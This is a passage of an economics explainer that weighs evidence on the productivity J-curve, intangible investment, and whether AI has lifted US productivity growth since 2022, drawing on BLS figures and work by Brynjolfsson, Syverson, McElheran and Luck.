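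Computers and software matter more because investment in them grew much faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues lacked similar company data for them, so they relied on earlier research that found a dollar of computer capital was associated with $12 of market value, give or take $4. They assumed $10, which implies $9 of hidden capital for every dollar a company records.

With this assumption, true TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Software accounts for most of the difference. A lower multiplier would make these figures smaller, and $10 may be too high because the method relies on competitive markets and accurate stock prices. A company would also be worth more than its recorded assets if it had monopoly profits or if its investors were too optimistic.

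### The J-curve makes the slowdown larger

If official statistics missed 15.9 percent of TFP, one might expect the missing part to explain the slowdown after 2004. In fact, the correction makes the slowdown larger:

| TFP growth, percent a year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1.63 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| Corrected for intangibles | 2.20 | 0.71 | 1.49 |

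The correction raises growth in both periods, but by more during the boom. In the late 1990s, when software investment was very rapid, the official figures understated growth by as much as 1.25 percentage points a year because of software alone. This error had fallen to almost zero by 2010 and had risen to only 0.3 points by the end of 2016.

Syverson (2022) concludes in a set of slides, *The Productivity J-Curve*, that the J-curve does not explain the slowdown. To explain it, the measurement error would have had to grow around 2004, but it shrank. The calculation assumes that each dollar of computer investment brought the same amount of hidden capital throughout. If the amount rose after 2004, the corrected slowdown would be smaller.

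The J-curve does little to explain the IT era's first slow phase either. The corrected figures imply that TFP in 1995 was only about 5 percent above its official level, after nearly three decades of accumulated error. The error averaged less than 0.2 percentage points a year, far too little to account for the slow growth that puzzled Solow. Correcting for intangibles therefore makes the changes in productivity growth in 1995 and 2004 sharper.

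It is a mistake to treat the chart as a picture of a J-curve. A single J-curve has one dip and one rise, whereas the chart has two slow phases and, in the earlier era, two fast ones. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* comes close to making this mistake when it describes the slow years after 1890 and the boom of 1915 as signs of a J-curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give factory reorganization as an example of intangible investment, but their estimates begin in the 1960s, so they do not cover electrification.

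### Is there a J-curve for AI?

In 2017 AI investment was just becoming large enough to affect national statistics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that the US economy would have had to produce $107 billion of uncounted investment that year to explain why output was growing more slowly than before the financial crisis. Companies had spent an estimated $26 billion to $39 billion on AI in 2016, so each dollar of AI spending would have needed to come with about $3 to $4 of uncounted investment. They considered this plausible for 2017, but not for earlier years, when spending on AI was much lower.

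In the 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson says that official figures can understate productivity growth for well over a decade and that it is too early to tell where AI is on its curve. National figures alone are therefore a poor test of AI's benefits, since slow growth could mean either that the benefits are hidden or that there are none.

Data on individual factories are more informative. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson (2025), studied AI in US manufacturing using Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021. Because of those dates, the surveys concern tools such as machine vision and forecasting software rather than chatbots. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that 22.8 percent of plants used at least some AI in 2021. Plants that had been more productive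 beforehand were no more or less likely to use it.

McElheran and colleagues found that AI use was associated with lower productivity at first. They scored plants on how much AI they used, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity. Using a second method designed to isolate AI's own effect, they estimated a loss of about 44 percent. That estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having staff with the right skills, and the researchers do not treat it as typical.

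Companies that adopted AI early and survived went on to grow faster. Among younger plants, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher labor productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. These results leave out companies that failed, so they probably make adopting AI look better than it was.

The pattern looks like a J-curve, but McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses mainly to real disruption and less to mismeasurement. Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from giving up management practices that had worked well. These results support an implementation lag more than the idea that statisticians are missing AI's benefits.

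The surveys also suggest that individual companies adjust fairly quickly. They do not show exactly when gains overtake losses, but some early adopters were growing faster within about four years. If most companies need only a few years to adjust, a 25-year national delay would have to come largely from companies adopting AI late, much as many factories waited decades for cheap electricity.

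## Has productivity since 2013 followed the earlier pattern?

Productivity growth picked up around the middle of 2022, not in 2013 as a literal reading of Syverson's chart implies. Economists disagree about whether AI contributed much to the increase.

### The second wave that did not come

Labor productivity grew 2.7 percent a year from 1933 to 1940, which corresponds to 2013 to 2020 in the IT era. In the 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson puts growth at about 1.5 percent a year throughout the 2010s. Annual figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2021), published just after the period ended, average 1.4 percent for the seven years from 2013 to 2020.

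Output per hour rises about 20 percent in seven years if it grows 2.7 percent a year, and about 10 percent if it grows 1.4 percent a year. If the two lines had been level when the second wave began, the modern line would have finished about 8.5 percent below the earlier one.

The result depends somewhat on how 2020 is treated. When restaurants and hotels closed, many jobs with low output per hour dropped out of the average, so measured productivity jumped. BLS later revised that jump upward. Calculating back from the current BLS index, using the annual growth rates in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series on the St. Louis Fed's website, gives growth of roughly 1.9 percent a year from 2013 to 2020 and a gap of about 5 percent. But Syverson thinks the pandemic jump was "probably mostly" a quirk of measurement. Growth from 2013 to 2019, which excludes the jump, was only 1.3 percent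 a year according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

None of these figures is close to 2.7 percent, so productivity growth in the IT era has not followed that of the portable power era with a fixed 80-year lag. The modern slowdown lasted about 18 years, compared with eight in the earlier era.

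Productivity figures from after 2013 can't refute Syverson's weaker claim that gains can come in more than one wave, because years without a second wave don't show that one is impossible. Evidence about the 1930s could refute it, since Syverson would have no example of a second wave if motors and engines had contributed nothing to growth in those years. The estimates that credit the era's great inventions with at most two-fifths of that growth already make the example less impressive.

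A forecast that AI will bring the IT era a second wave of faster productivity growth is easier to test, provided it has a deadline. It would fail if AI became routine in most businesses and productivity still grew only 1.5 percent a year over the following decade. Faster growth alone would not confirm it, since growth can speed up for other reasons. The evidence would be stronger if the gains also outlasted a business cycle, appeared in TFP, and were larger in the industries that use AI most.

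### How large is the recent rise?

Syverson estimates that labor productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. In the latest official figures, published on November 5 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), nonfarm business productivity grew 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier.

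U.S. productivity growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. The recent rate matches the average since 1947 but remains below the pace of the 1995–2004 boom.

Productivity figures for single quarters are a poor guide to the trend, partly because they get revised. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported annualized productivity growth of 5.2 percent for the third quarter of 2025, but it has since revised that figure down to 4.5 percent.

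The rise has put Gordon well behind in a bet he made with Brynjolfsson on Long Bets, a website for public wagers about the future. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. It has grown by 2.2 percent a year so far, so Gordon can win only if growth averages less than about 1 percent a year for the rest of the period, which would be slower than in the 2010s. Brynjolfsson could win even if AI contributed nothing, because the bet doesn't depend on the cause of the growth.

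### Has the harvest begun?

Brynjolfsson believes that AI is contributing to productivity growth. In a *Financial Times* article in February 2026, he estimated that US productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade. He wrote that the country was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", the part of the J-curve in which earlier spending pays off. Ma (2026) explains in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that the estimate came after the government cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Because the economy still seemed to be growing at a healthy rate with so few extra workers, the revision implied higher productivity.

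Brynjolfsson warned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth. The official figure for productivity growth in 2025 is now 2.3 percent, lower than both his estimate and the 2024 figure. One reason for optimism in February was a forecast of 3.7 percent GDP growth for the fourth quarter of 2025. BLS now puts that quarter's growth in nonfarm business output, which covers about three-quarters of GDP, at an annual rate of only 1.0 percent.

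Recent TFP data are also a problem for the harvest idea, because a J-curve harvest should raise measured TFP growth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), TFP growth fell from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. BLS has since raised its labor productivity growth figures by 0.2 points for both years, which leaves the drop between them about the same. TFP growth did improve over the longer run, however, from 0.6 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 to 1.0 percent a year between 2019 and 2025.

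The timing is also odd, because companies were still rapidly increasing their spending on AI in 2025. If they were also spending more on training staff and reorganizing, the J-curve implies that official figures understated productivity growth that year and that the harvest phase had not yet started.

Syverson is more cautious than his co-author. He points out that productivity growth rose when AI investment was still very small relative to the economy. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, several months after the date from which he measures the rise. Americans had also been changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which fits the timing better. Syverson thinks AI may have started to contribute since then, and that an important role for AI becomes more plausible the longer growth stays high. Sustained growth would be evidence against temporary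 causes, such as a rebound from the pandemic, but it would not distinguish AI from other lasting causes.

### Did the industries that use AI speed up?

Comparing industries is a more direct test than looking at national totals. If AI is raising productivity, growth should have increased more in sectors that use it heavily, such as information, finance and professional services, than in mining, construction, or hotels and restaurants.

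Syverson measured AI use with a 2025 Census Bureau survey that asked companies whether they had adopted AI, giving larger employers more weight. He calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's annual productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. He then subtracted the contribution in 2007–2019 from that in 2019–2025.

Sectors that used more AI tended to increase their contributions by more, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. Retail is the main exception, with low AI use and a large gain. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson is right to describe excluding retail as living "dangerously", because with so few sectors, dropping the least convenient one can often strengthen a correlation.

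There are other reasons not to rely on the version without retail. Weighting by hours makes any change look large in a big employer such as retail and small in a small sector. The method shows which sectors drove the national speed-up, which is not quite the same as whether AI users sped up. The comparison also starts in 2019, so it includes several years of growth before most companies had any generative AI. Retail's gains might even be a late return on older technology such as online ordering. That would be a second wave of gains from IT itself, with AI playing little part, though Syverson does not test this.

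Industry figures for TFP are just as mixed. From 2019 to 2024, TFP grew 2.5 percent a year in professional and technical services, as one would expect if AI helped, but it grew at the same rate in mining, where companies produced slightly less with far fewer workers and machines (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). In 2024, TFP grew fastest in retail and agriculture, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025).

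### Are companies just shedding spare workers?

Luck offers a different explanation in the CSIS analysis. Many companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to return. As they let these workers go, or stopped replacing those who left, output per hour rose without any new technology. Such gains end once the spare workers are gone.

Luck starts by observing that output has not sped up. In the boom of the late 1990s, output grew about 5 percent a year, well above its usual 3 percent. After the recession that ended in 2009, productivity rose because companies cut hours faster than output fell. Luck thinks the years since 2022 look more like 2009 than the late 1990s. Simple averages of the official annual figures show why. The figures for the earlier period come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9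 percent in 2019*.

| Average growth, percent a year | Output per hour | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 2023–2025 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from slower growth in hours, but this depends on the baseline. Compared with the whole period from 2007 to 2019, which includes a deep recession, output growth has risen from 2.1 to 2.7 percent a year. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) also describes output growth as above average. Luck writes that hours are falling, but BLS data show them rising slightly in 2025 and 2026.

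The table also cannot show why hours grew so slowly. Companies may have shed spare workers, struggled to find new ones, or needed fewer because of better technology. If there were fewer people to hire, keeping output growing at 3 percent a year would be an achievement.

Luck therefore compared industries using six measures of how exposed each one is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. None predicted which industries had a slowdown in hours growth or a speedup in productivity growth after 2022. A measure of how many extra workers an industry had kept through 2021 did predict the slowdown in hours growth, even when he included the AI measures in the same calculation.

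This is good evidence that AI had not transformed whole industries by 2024, when the detailed data end. It is weaker evidence that spare workers explain the rise in productivity, because Luck reports a link between spare workers and hours, not productivity itself. Measured productivity was also unusually high in 2021, when companies with too many workers should have had low productivity. The closure of restaurants and similar businesses could have hidden the effect of the extra workers.

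He also cites a San Francisco Fed estimate of TFP that removes the effect of companies working their existing staff and equipment harder. That measure grew only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew about 2.5 percent. One year is too short to settle much, but a large gain from AI should have appeared in the TFP measure.

In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office added a boost from AI to its forecast of productivity growth for the first time. It estimates that an error of 0.1 percentage points a year in that forecast changes federal borrowing by about $300 billion over a decade. Luck calculates that the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more if the part of the recent rise that comes from slower growth in hours worked disappeared.

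Some private forecasters see AI's effects in narrower data. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noted in early 2026 that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell. Brown accepted that earlier job cuts were probably a correction for overhiring, but the cuts had continued during a boom. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote the same month that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", an update of Solow's remark about computers. Both could be right, since a few industries can gain a lot before national figures change.

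### Could AI work faster than past technologies?

Syverson writes that past general purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. The increase since 2022 is smaller, with growth about 0.7 points faster than in the 2010s. If this faster growth lasted ten years, GDP per person would end up about 7 percent higher than otherwise.

Some enthusiasts expect AI to add 5 to 10 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Syverson replies that no one has ever observed such an increase across a whole economy. Adding 1.5 points a year for two decades makes output per hour about 35 percent higher than it would have been. Adding 5 points a year would produce most of that gain in five years.

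Productivity has grown this fast in individual sectors. TFP in American factories rose 5.3 percent a year in the 1920s, but factories produced only about a quarter of the economy's output. If growth rises by 5 points in a quarter of the economy and stays the same elsewhere, the national rate rises by about 1.25 points. For AI to add 5 points nationally, it would have to bring similar gains to almost every industry at once, including construction and restaurants, where few companies use it.

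In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Martin Baily, David Byrne (who also wrote about the IT revolution in 2013) and their co-authors give one reason AI might be different. They compare it with three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity until everyone had one, the electric dynamo kept prompting further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive. They find signs that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, so its benefits could last longer than those of an invention like the light bulb. But they also note that companies have historically been slow to adopt revolutionary technologies, and the speed of adoption determines how much growth rises in any one year.

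The lack of a precedent is a reason for doubt, but not a strong one, because there have been only a few general purpose technologies and none of the earlier ones could do research. An increase of 5 percentage points would at least be easy to recognize, since output per hour would be growing about 7 percent a year, compared with 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.
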